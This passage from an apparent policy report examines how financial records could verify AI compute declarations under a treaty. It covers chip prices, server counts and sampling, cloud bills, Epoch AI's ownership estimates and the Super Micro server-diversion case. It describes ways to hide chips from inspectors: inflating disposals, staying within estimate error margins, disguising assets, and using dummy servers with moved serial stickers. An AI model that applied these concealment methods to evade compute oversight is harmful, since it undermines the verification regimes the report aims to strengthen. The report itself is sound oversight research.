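*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) puts Nvidia's own DGX H100 system at $400,000, or $50,000 per chip. For the newer B200, *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports a supplier's quotation of $600,000 for a system with eight chips, including networking hardware. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) uses a 2025 price of $40,000 for a single B200 and gives its speed as 2,250 trillion FLOP per second. The conversion to H100-equivalents is:

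H100-equivalents = number of chips × speed of one chip ÷ 989 trillion FLOP per second

One B200 is therefore about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

| What the $2.85 billion bought | Price per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents bought | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers (*Who Pays for Thinking?*) | $35,600 | 80,000 | 35,000 |
| The same, plus 18% for networking and storage | $42,000 | 67,800 | 22,800 |
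| DGX H100 systems (*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*) | $50,000 | 57,000 | 12,000 |
| B200 systems (*DumpsterCluster*) | $33,000 | 86,500 | 41,500 |
| B200 chips alone (*To Store or To Regenerate?*) | $17,600 | 162,100 | 117,100 |

The last row is an extreme case, because the company would also need servers for the chips. Even without that row, the gap ranges from 12,000 to 41,500. An accounts clerk could remove much of this uncertainty by reading the model number on one invoice.

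The inspector could also calculate the price that would make the declaration true. For that, the company would have had to buy only 45,000 H100-equivalents, at about $63,000 each. That is more than any price in the table, and more than the DGX price with 18% added for networking and storage. She could then ask the company for an invoice showing that price. This is probably a better use of the balance than arguing over standard errors, because it gives the company a specific claim to prove.

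Prices also go out of date quickly. *To Store or To Regenerate?* finds that the price of a given amount of computing speed has fallen by about 30% a year across successive data-centre chips. Prices from a six-month-old list would be about 20% too high, so the inspector would estimate too few chips and might miss a real gap between the computing power bought and the amount declared.

Nuclear accountants work with much smaller errors. The IAEA expects a standard error of 0.2% when it closes the balance at a uranium enrichment plant and 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant. Only one of the seven facility types it lists, separate waste stores at 25%, has a larger expected error than the 15% in the invented case.

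### Counting servers instead of dollars

The inspector can avoid most of the price problem by counting chips. If the goods receipts show 10,000 servers with eight H100s each, she knows the company received 80,000 chips, whatever it paid for them. If the count has a standard error of 0.5%, or 400 chips, a gap of 35,000 between the count and the declaration is more than 80 standard errors. Even a gap of 1,000 would be detectable if the opening stock and the disposals were equally well documented.

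The IAEA makes the same distinction for nuclear material. When a plant handles material in bulk, such as powder or liquid, the IAEA expects some to be unaccounted for because measurements are never exact. When a plant handles separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the amount unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Chips are separate items, so a treaty body with access to unit counts could apply the stricter standard.

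Counts still go wrong when people use different units. If a warehouse worker entered 100 racks of 72 chips as 100 servers of eight, the records would understate the delivery by 6,400 chips.

Serial numbers are better still because they show which servers are missing. Each server on an invoice should appear on the declared register, in a record of stored equipment or on a disposal certificate. Serial numbers also help expose a company that moves the same servers between two sites so that inspectors count them twice. The IAEA calls this trick "borrowing" and sometimes inspects several plants at once to prevent it.

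An auditor need not trace all 10,000 servers. The IAEA uses this formula to decide how many items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D the number of bad items among them and β the acceptable chance of missing all of them. If 125 of the 10,000 servers were missing from the register, an auditor would need to trace 183 servers chosen at random to have a 90% chance of finding at least one that was missing. One internal auditor could probably do that in a few days if the serial numbers were on file. The sample would not help if the company had kept the purchase out of the records used to draw it.

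Disposals are the easiest part of the balance to abuse. If the invented company claimed to have scrapped 40,000 H100-equivalents instead of 5,000, the gap would disappear. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with material that an operator reports as waste or loss. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners" because, if nobody verifies them, an operator can use them to set the material unaccounted for (MUF) to any value.

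Instead of misreporting its disposals, a patient company could hide chips within the price estimate's margin of error. If inspectors relied on that estimate and investigated only gaps above 24,000 chips, a company that hid exactly 24,000 would have a 50% chance of avoiding an investigation. The chance of an investigation would reach 90% only if the company hid about 39,000.

The company might hide 10,000 a year. The IAEA looks for slow losses like this by adding up the differences between recorded and measured nuclear material over several periods. If the inspector's errors were random and the company bought the same amount each year, the running total would take six years to exceed two standard errors. If she used a price that was too high by the same percentage every year, her errors would never cancel out, and she might not notice the hidden amount at all.

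### From missing chips to FLOP and megawatts

The formula Avellar and Grunewald use for their cloud audit also works for chips a company owns. At 40% utilisation, the 35,000 missing H100s would together perform about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. They would reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the Scher draft would ban training, in about 20 hours, and about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a range for utilisation from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware, with developers commonly reaching about 50% in training. For a gap this large, the exact figure hardly matters to the main conclusion, because even at 1% the missing chips would perform about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, well above the proposed ban's threshold.

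*Who Pays for Thinking?* adds 10% to each server's power draw, which brings the total to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At full load, the same 35,000 chips would draw about 49 megawatts and use 430 million kilowatt-hours a year. That electricity would cost about $65 million at the paper's assumed rate of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $30 million for a company with a long-term contract at 7 cents.

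Both sums are small beside the $1.25 billion for the chips. The chips would cost about $250 million a year if depreciated over five years, so the hidden cluster would add much more to the asset register than to the electricity account. But a 49-megawatt load at a site declared as a warehouse would be obvious to anyone who saw the meter reading. If all the chips were in one building, it would probably be found by satellite too.

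An inspector can calculate a minimum number of chips from electricity meter readings. If each H100 draws at most 1.4 kilowatts and a hall of H100s uses an average of 49 megawatts, the hall must contain at least 35,000 of them. It could contain many more, because idle chips draw far less power than busy ones. *Who Pays for Thinking?* assumes that a chip draws 10–15% of its rated power when it is not generating output.

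The minimum also depends on the chip model. Nvidia lists a maximum power draw of about 14.3 kilowatts for its system of eight B200s. With the same 10% allowance, B200s with the computing power of 35,000 H100s would draw about 30 megawatts. An inspector who assumed the chips were H100s would underestimate the computing power by more than a third.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* favors accounting for chips over accounting for electricity, mainly because electricity has so many other uses. That seems right for anyone working from financial records. Electricity bills are more useful for checking claims about the chips, such as a claim that they are in storage.

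### Converting a cloud bill

To convert a rental bill into computing power, the inspector divides it by the hourly price per chip to get chip-hours, then converts those hours into FLOP with the same formula.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or roughly 32,500 chips running for 90 days. The cost depends greatly on where the company rents the chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an average price of $2.74 an hour in mid-October, based on an index of actual deals at specialist cloud companies, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, the run would cost about $192 million.

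The largest clouds charge customers without a discount far more than specialist providers do. *AquiLLM* (2026) found September prices of about $7 to $11 an hour at the large clouds and $2 to $3.50 at specialist providers. *Spotlight* (2026) found that June prices at Amazon, Google and Microsoft averaged $10.08 for standard rental and $2.87 for "spot" capacity, spare computing power that the provider can take back at short notice. The run would cost about $708 million at the standard price and $202 million at the spot price.

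An accounts clerk who saw only a total of $200 million therefore couldn't tell whether it bought 20 million chip-hours or 70 million. The detailed bill lists the hours. Without it, the inspector would need the contract, since a large customer rarely pays the advertised price. Even a recent average price might mislead her if the market had shifted since. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described an oversupply that had developed within weeks.

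Small forbidden runs would be cheap. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, or about $1.9 million at the October price. If a company spent hundreds of millions of dollars on cloud services, ordinary monthly variation in its spending could hide that amount.

A bill is better evidence that a customer did not perform a large run than that it did. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer's total computing power is an upper limit on any single job, even if nobody knows what the jobs were. On assumptions that favour a large run, with a price of $2 an hour and 90% utilisation, a customer that paid a provider $20 million could have performed at most about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If credits and discounts did not distort the price, an inspector could be confident that the customer had not performed a run of 10^26 FLOP with that provider.

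### Why money measures capacity better than use

A company that owns a chip pays most of its cost whether the chip is busy or idle. *Who Pays for Thinking?* estimates about $2.40 per busy hour for the equipment, its financing and the space it occupies. Electricity at full load would add about 21 cents an hour at the paper's rate. If a company already owned its chips, a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would add only about $150,000 to its electricity bill.

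The purchase records can show that the company had enough chips for the run, but the decision to perform it leaves almost no financial trace. Financial evidence would therefore be much more useful for checking compliance with a treaty that limited how many chips a company could own than with one that limited what the company did with them.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) explain why cost is also a poor guide to the computing power behind a particular model. Paying people to write training data costs a lot but uses no computing power, while generating the data with a model costs little but uses a lot of it. They also argue that DeepSeek's widely quoted $6 million budget for its V3 model left out the training of another model, R1, whose abilities DeepSeek partly transferred to V3. Comparing the $6 million with a declaration would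 therefore have checked only part of the project.

They recommend separate legal thresholds for cost and compute, so that each can cover cases the other misses. For example, a developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much computing power the supplier used, but auditors can check what the developer paid. They would also require a report listing the cost and compute of each activity, with reasons for any estimates. Finance staff could check the costs against the ledger even if they could not judge the compute figures.

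The report would not replace the balance of chips, because Casper and colleagues exclude hardware purchases from their definition of development. An inspector would need both and would have to connect them using the hours the chips were available.

For example, the 100,000 chips that the invented company declared could supply 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A declared training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation would account for about 70 million of them. If the company's engineers actually achieved 50%, the run would have needed only 56 million, and the other 14 million would be enough for a secret run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

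*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests assuming high utilisation to prevent this, but an honest, inefficient company might then be unable to explain all its chip-hours. Purchase records could not settle such a dispute, so technical staff would have to show how efficiently the software ran.

### What an auditor would consider too small

External auditors aim to find only errors large enough to matter to readers of a company's accounts. This threshold is called materiality, and for a profitable company a common starting point is 5% of pre-tax profit. If a company's pre-tax profit is $100 billion, its auditors might tolerate errors of up to $5 billion. That would buy about 140,000 H100-equivalents at $35,600 each, four times the number missing in the invented case.

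In practice, auditors usually plan their tests around a lower figure, so that several small errors do not add up to a large one, and they list many errors well below it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission warned in 1999 that companies and auditors should not rely on a percentage alone, because a small misstatement could still matter if, for instance, it concealed an unlawful transaction.

But if the company has recorded its chips correctly, its accounts don't misstate them, however low the auditors set the materiality threshold. The auditors would find $1.25 billion of properly recorded equipment and have no reason to compare it with the declaration.

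If managers disguised the chips as another kind of asset, they might create an error that auditors could find, but its effect on profit could be small. Suppose they recorded the $1.25 billion as part of a building and depreciated it over 30 years instead of five. The company would overstate its annual profit by about $208 million, or 0.2% of $100 billion. An auditor who tested that building might well find the servers, but one who looked only for large errors in profit would probably miss them.

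A treaty could avoid these problems by asking auditors for a separate opinion on the declaration. It would have to set the tolerance in chips, because a percentage of profit would let the most profitable companies hide the most chips. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators publish acceptable estimation methods and margins of error for their own accounting rules, and a treaty body could do the same.

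### The smallest violation that someone could notice

The limits below are rough estimates for three invented organisations. They assume that somebody has both the financial records and the declaration, and that nobody has forged the records.

A cloud company that spends $100 billion a year on AI servers at $285,000 each would buy about 350,000 servers, or 2.8 million H100-equivalents. An estimate based on price, with a standard error of 15%, would be almost useless for checking the company's declaration, because the gap between the two would have to exceed 840,000 H100-equivalents to pass two standard errors. A count with a standard error of 0.5% would lower that threshold to about 28,000.

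Serial numbers could in principle reveal two missing servers, enough to reach the Scher draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but in practice so small a gap would be lost among innocent mismatches. At the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the company would replace more than 12,000 of those chips a year. An auditor would have to trace about 6,400 servers to have a 90% chance of finding 1,000 hidden chips. Someone looking at the central records would probably notice a violation only if it involved tens of thousands of chips. An asset manager responsible for one building could notice a violation of a few hundred chips there.

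A start-up is much easier to check. Suppose it owns no chips and rents 2,000 H100s all year at $2.74 an hour each, for about $4 million a month. Renting extra chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP would add $1.9 million, raising one month's bill by almost half, and the person who approved the invoice would almost certainly ask why. Buying two servers for $570,000 would probably attract attention too, since the company had never bought any. But the start-up could do the same run in about 15 days on the chips it already rents, without changing its bill.

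At a ministry, the size of purchase that could go unnoticed depends on which budget pays for it. If a ministry spends $20 billion a year, including $200 million on computing, a thousand H100s costing $35.6 million in total would take up 18% of the computing budget, and the staff who manage it would almost certainly notice. They might notice even 50 chips, at $1.8 million, if the ministry had no obvious use for AI servers. If officials instead paid for the thousand chips from a large construction programme, the purchase would be less than 0.2% of the ministry's total spending. A state auditor who tolerated errors of 1% of that total could overlook $200 million, enough for about 5,600 chips. The construction programme's own accountant would be more likely to notice, provided that the invoice described the servers accurately.

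## What outside analysts have worked out from company accounts

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimates how many AI chips the largest companies own and use. It works mainly from published accounts, analysts' reports and statements to investors, without access to anyone's purchase orders or asset registers. A few chip makers and cloud companies have published actual chip counts, so analysts can check how well financial figures predict compute.

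### Dividing revenue by price

Epoch AI starts with the seller's accounts to estimate how many AI chips have been sold. According to the *Methodology* for its chip sales dataset, Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, and its executives usually indicate how much came from each generation of chips. Epoch divides that revenue by an average price drawn from press reports and analysts. In the year to January 2025, for example, the revenue was $102.3 billion. If 80% came from the H100 and the similar H200, at an average of $28,200 each, Nvidia sold about 2.9 million of them.

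The price and mix of chips are uncertain, so Epoch uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the range. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the typical range at about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so an estimate of 100,000 chips would usually have a range of about 67,000 to 150,000.

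In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million for Hopper, about 8% above his figure, and 2.54 million for Blackwell, about 15% below it.

The Hopper result makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch took Huang's figure into account when it set its prices. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its researchers fixed a bug that had made the model's prices too high. The corrected model then estimated more Hopper chips than Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions.

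Epoch's estimate for Amazon was much less accurate. Amazon designs its own Trainium chips and does not report revenue from them separately. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated the number of chips in two large data centres from satellite images and company statements, then assumed that these were about half the total. This gave 2.5 million second-generation Trainium chips (plausible range 2 to 3 million). In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, well below that range.

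Even a correct spending total can lead to a wrong estimate of computing power. Google buys its own AI chips, called TPUs, through the chip company Broadcom. In January 2026 Epoch revised its assumptions about Broadcom's profit margins and about which TPU models Google had bought. The revision raised its estimate of total cost by less than 3% but its estimate of computing power by 36%.

### Assigning the chips to buyers

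Nvidia does not publish what each customer bought, but it has said several times that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much of that half came from each company. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip owners dataset combines these sources. For 2024, it assigns 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 11% to Meta and 8% each to Amazon and Google. It also estimates that the biggest buyers received 3–6% more chips than their share of revenue implies, because they probably pay lower prices.

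Epoch then compares these shares with each buyer's capital spending, the money a company spends on buildings and equipment. The comparison works reasonably well for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips. If Meta had still accounted for only 11% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in a year when Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres. Epoch found that implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

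A second check, which estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, gave 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. The method is therefore too imprecise to show whether Meta's share was 11% or 13%. In 2025 that difference was worth about $4 billion, more than the $1.25 billion cost of the hidden chips in the previous section's invented company.

The check is much less useful for Google and Amazon. Google spent about $90 billion on capital projects in 2025, including $12–13 billion on TPUs and probably several times that on the infrastructure TPUs need. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses for its retail business as well as its own chips. Neither company says how much it paid Nvidia, so a wide range of Nvidia purchases would fit the same total.

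### The 15.7 million with a named owner

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch's data to show how much of the world's compute outsiders can trace. They found that 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 78%, had a named owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to others, a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units "chips", but Epoch counts H100-equivalents, and one Nvidia GB200 chip counts as about 2.5.

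In its latest breakdown, Epoch AI calculates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Adding about 850,000 H100-equivalents for the cloud company CoreWeave and 550,000 for xAI brings the total for these seven companies to 15.7 million. The breakdown leaves out the first quarter of 2026 because Epoch had not finalised its figures. Epoch has since added a separate estimate of 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled into China.

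Epoch divided estimated sales, totaling 15.7 million H100-equivalents, among customers according to estimated shares. It did not follow the chips from factory to buyer, so "traced" is too strong a word. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total.

They expect that further research could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million without a known owner, and they treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But a company can own chips openly and still leave them out of a declaration, so a hidden cluster could equally be among the 15.7 million. The data has also contained an error about as large as this limit. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* for chip owners, the institute found in April 2026 that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the "other" category by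 around a million H100-equivalents.

### Owning chips and using them

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so it shows almost none for either developer. The opposite problem arises with Google and Meta, which own millions of H100-equivalents but use many of them for advertising or, in Google's case, rent them out.

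Epoch AI therefore released a separate dataset of chip users in September 2026. The December 2025 estimates below come from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the last column is based on the owners dataset.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | H100-equivalents owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Almost none |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | About 5 million (all of Google) |
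| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Almost none |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | About 2.3 million (all of Meta) |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | About 0.55 million |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, most of it rented. Asset registers alone would therefore omit nearly all the compute used by two leading developers.

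The same article shows how large an innocent gap between purchases and use can be. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation took three months, or about 12 million if it took six.

OpenAI provides the best test of estimating rented compute from spending, because it has also disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the power figures imply that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while its reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion that year implies 1.64 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. Epoch prefers the power figures, partly because converting an annual bill into the number of chips in use on December 31 requires guessing how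 quickly spending rose during the year.

The gap between the two methods is even larger for Anthropic. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was $6.8 billion, about 42% of OpenAI's. But in a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it rents many cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. The memo could also be wrong, since OpenAI was describing a competitor.

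### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek stated in a technical report that training its V3 model cost $5.576 million. A month later, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, many commentators took this figure as the cost of building a leading AI system. In response, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips.

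The two figures differ by a factor of nearly 290, yet both could be correct. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million chip-hours of V3's training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It stated in its report that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the price of buying any chips. SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of all the servers that the two companies had built up over several years and used for many projects. Its figure is much less certain, because DeepSeek has not published a full list of its chips.

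Each number would help check a different declaration. The chip-hours behind the $5.576 million are good evidence about one training run. At 40% utilisation, they come to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the Scher draft's limit. But DeepSeek used only 2,048 chips for the run, about 4% of the stock that SemiAnalysis estimated, so an inspector who relied on the training cost would miss nearly all the hardware.

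The $1.6 billion figure also has a problem, because many of the 50,000 chips were probably H20s, which Nvidia slowed to about 15% of an H100's speed to comply with US export rules. If so, the stock amounted to far fewer than 50,000 H100-equivalents. An asset manager at High-Flyer could have settled this from the asset register, but outsiders were still arguing about it months later.

### OpenAI's experiments

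Even an accurate total for a developer's compute spending doesn't show how large its training runs were. In October 2025 Epoch estimated from press reports of OpenAI's finances that the company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Roughly $2 billion went to running models for users and $5 billion to research and development. Probably well under $1 billion of the research and development spending went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

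If OpenAI had declared only those final runs, and they had cost a full $1 billion, the other $4 billion would have paid for about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. That is enough for 28 runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Outsiders can't tell whether the money bought thousands of small experiments or a few very large runs, though the company's own cloud-cost specialist might know.

### What companies tell investors

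US securities rules require a listed company to describe the large payments it has committed to make, and accounting standards require it to disclose long-term purchases that it cannot cancel. The company reports these commitments as sums of money and does not have to state how many chips they cover.

The accounts of listed AI developers may not show how much money they spent on compute. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported $16.76 billion for "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025. Epoch AI thinks most of this went to AI research and development, but it also covers philanthropy, legal costs and staff. Alphabet does not say how much of it was spent on compute.

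Suppliers' filings are sometimes more revealing than the developers' own. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 mentions an "AI research and deployment company" whose cloud rentals contributed a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue. This is almost certainly OpenAI, which describes itself in those words, but the report does not give the amount. CoreWeave's filing for the first quarter of 2026 is more useful. Two customers, probably Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 45% and 20% of its $2 billion in revenue, and no other customer accounted for more than 10%. Epoch could therefore infer that Meta was then paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the annual value of a contract the two companies had announced.

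Outsiders still have to guess how many chips Anthropic has ordered. Broadcom has told investors that Anthropic ordered $21 billion of Google's newest TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for each of these chips, and at that price $21 billion would buy 1.75 million. But Broadcom's chief executive spoke of supplying one gigawatt in 2026, which Epoch converts to about 600,000 chips. Without the purchase order, outsiders cannot tell whether the two figures differ because Anthropic is paying more per chip, the price includes complete racks, or some of the order will arrive after 2026.

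A rental agreement with xAI is similarly hard to convert into a number of chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. At October's market price of $2.74 an hour, $15 billion would rent about 625,000 H100s for a year. Anthropic could be renting a large part of Colossus 2 or paying well above the market price, and the total alone is consistent with either.

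### How much a count would help

Amazon's disclosure of its chip count gives a rough idea of how much such counts help outside analysts. Before the disclosure, Epoch's estimate was about 80% too high. With the count, Epoch suggests an error of around 10%, mostly because Amazon said the chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or running, and because the figure dated from five weeks after the end of the year.

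CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024, and it published its power capacity for each quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company owned about 520,000 GPUs by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 507,000 to 534,000, or about 3% either way. That range may be too narrow, because Epoch assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of models as Nvidia's other customers outside China.

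Epoch's 90% range for Meta's Nvidia chips is 1.43 to 2.38 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 475,000 either side of the middle. An insider who could count the same chips with the 0.5% standard error assumed in the previous section would have a range of about 15,000 either side. At $35,600 each, Meta could buy 100,000 undeclared H100s for about $3.6 billion and stay within Epoch's range, but the insider would detect the discrepancy.

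Insiders have the greatest advantage over outside analysts at smaller companies. Epoch puts most of these companies in its "other" category without estimating them separately, so an outsider would have nothing to compare with a declaration of 1,000 chips. The company's own asset manager might be able to check the declaration in an afternoon.

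## Forged documents and dummy servers in the Super Micro case

Fake equipment can make an asset count wrong. US prosecutors allege that in August 2025 a smuggling ring prepared thousands of fake servers for auditors to inspect, when the real ones were already in China. The real servers came from Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds machines around Nvidia's chips. The case concerns US export controls, but the auditors had to establish whether a buyer still had the chips it had paid for, much as a treaty inspector would.

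### The orders from Company-1

On March 19, 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers in the company's name. Super Micro sent the servers to its own facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China without the required US licence. To get the orders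 approved inside Super Micro, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false papers naming Company-1 as the end user, the organisation that would run the machines.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the group diverted at least $510 million of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At $285,000 for an eight-chip H100 server, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,800 servers containing 70,000 chips. This estimate is rough because the case also involves the H200 and the more expensive B200.

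Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identifies Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok-based company, and names the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several final customers. Both identifications come from unnamed sources. US authorities have not publicly accused either company, and Alibaba denies any involvement.

### Super Micro's own checks

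The first known warning came from sales figures. Company-1 accounted for nearly $100 million of Super Micro's revenue in the quarter ending in June 2024, and this rapid increase in sales led Super Micro to audit the customer and pause shipments that October. Its compliance team paused them again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold. That spring, $510 million of servers allegedly went to China, more than five times the quarterly total that had prompted the first audit.

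According to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed, and that Chang helped Company-1's executives manage the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

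The compliance team ordered another review in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that Sun prepared for it by staging the dummy servers, which were non-working copies of Super Micro's machines. They also allege that Company-1 paid to entertain one of the auditors during the visit.

The compliance team noticed the unusual sales and stopped shipments twice, which is roughly what one would hope for from someone watching the sales records. The investigation that followed was weaker, because it relied on leases and warehouses that the customer had arranged, and because a board member was allegedly working against it. A comment quoted in Fortune (2026) that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme is therefore only partly fair.

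Some of the replicas reappeared at a US government inspection in December 2025. Before the inspectors arrived, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

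### What Sun admitted and Liaw denies

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the charges announced in March. His plea confirms a conspiracy to divert servers, but it does not establish every detail in the indictment or show that Liaw or Chang took part.

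Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in March 2027. Reports about Chang conflict. Bloomberg reported in May that he had also pleaded not guilty, but Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, wrote in October that Chang had not appeared in court. Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027.

Super Micro is not a defendant. *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) describes the company as a victim of schemes that deceived both its compliance team and federal authorities. Its independent directors then investigated with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. The company announced in August that they had found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the alleged scheme (Supermicro, 2026). They also did not find that the company had sold controlled products directly to known restricted parties. This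 does not contradict the prosecutors, who allege that the sales went through an intermediary. The company dismissed or otherwise disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development.

The directors also found no evidence that the alleged diversion had made the company's past financial statements unreliable. That finding is plausible even if every allegation is true, because Company-1 really ordered the servers, Super Micro delivered them, and the revenue was real. The three-way match would not have raised an exception at either company, and an external auditor could have traced each sale from order to payment without learning that the servers were later diverted.

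An earlier internal investigation shows how little a review of selected transactions can establish. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Super Micro concluded the investigation in 2024, after its auditor, EY, resigned partway through an audit. The investigators reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. According to the prosecutors' timeline, the smuggling was under way at the time. It is unclear whether any of the 11 transactions involved Company-1.

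### How the scheme came to light

Nobody has publicly explained what first made US officials suspicious. Several days after the August 2025 audit, the Commerce Department's export-control agency asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, and the request was still in force when prosecutors brought charges seven months later. Officials therefore had doubts about the customer before they inspected its warehouse in December. Someone at Super Micro may have alerted them, or they may already have been investigating.

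Neither the U.S. Department of Justice nor Bloomberg credits an accountant or any other employee with reporting the scheme, so the case provides no evidence that a finance insider would come forward. It is still good evidence that sales data can raise suspicion.

More charges may follow. Gerut reports that Super Micro received a federal grand jury subpoena for documents about the people named in the indictment, and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has requested records about the company's customers.

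### The Taiwan indictment

A separate case in Taiwan involves a much smaller order and a different way of avoiding checks. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people over exports to China of servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, citing the trade newspaper Digitimes, describes the controls they allegedly evaded. Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary sold these servers only to approved buyers, who had to promise not to re-export them or sell them to restricted customers. Any order of eight or more was supposed to trigger an on-site inspection.

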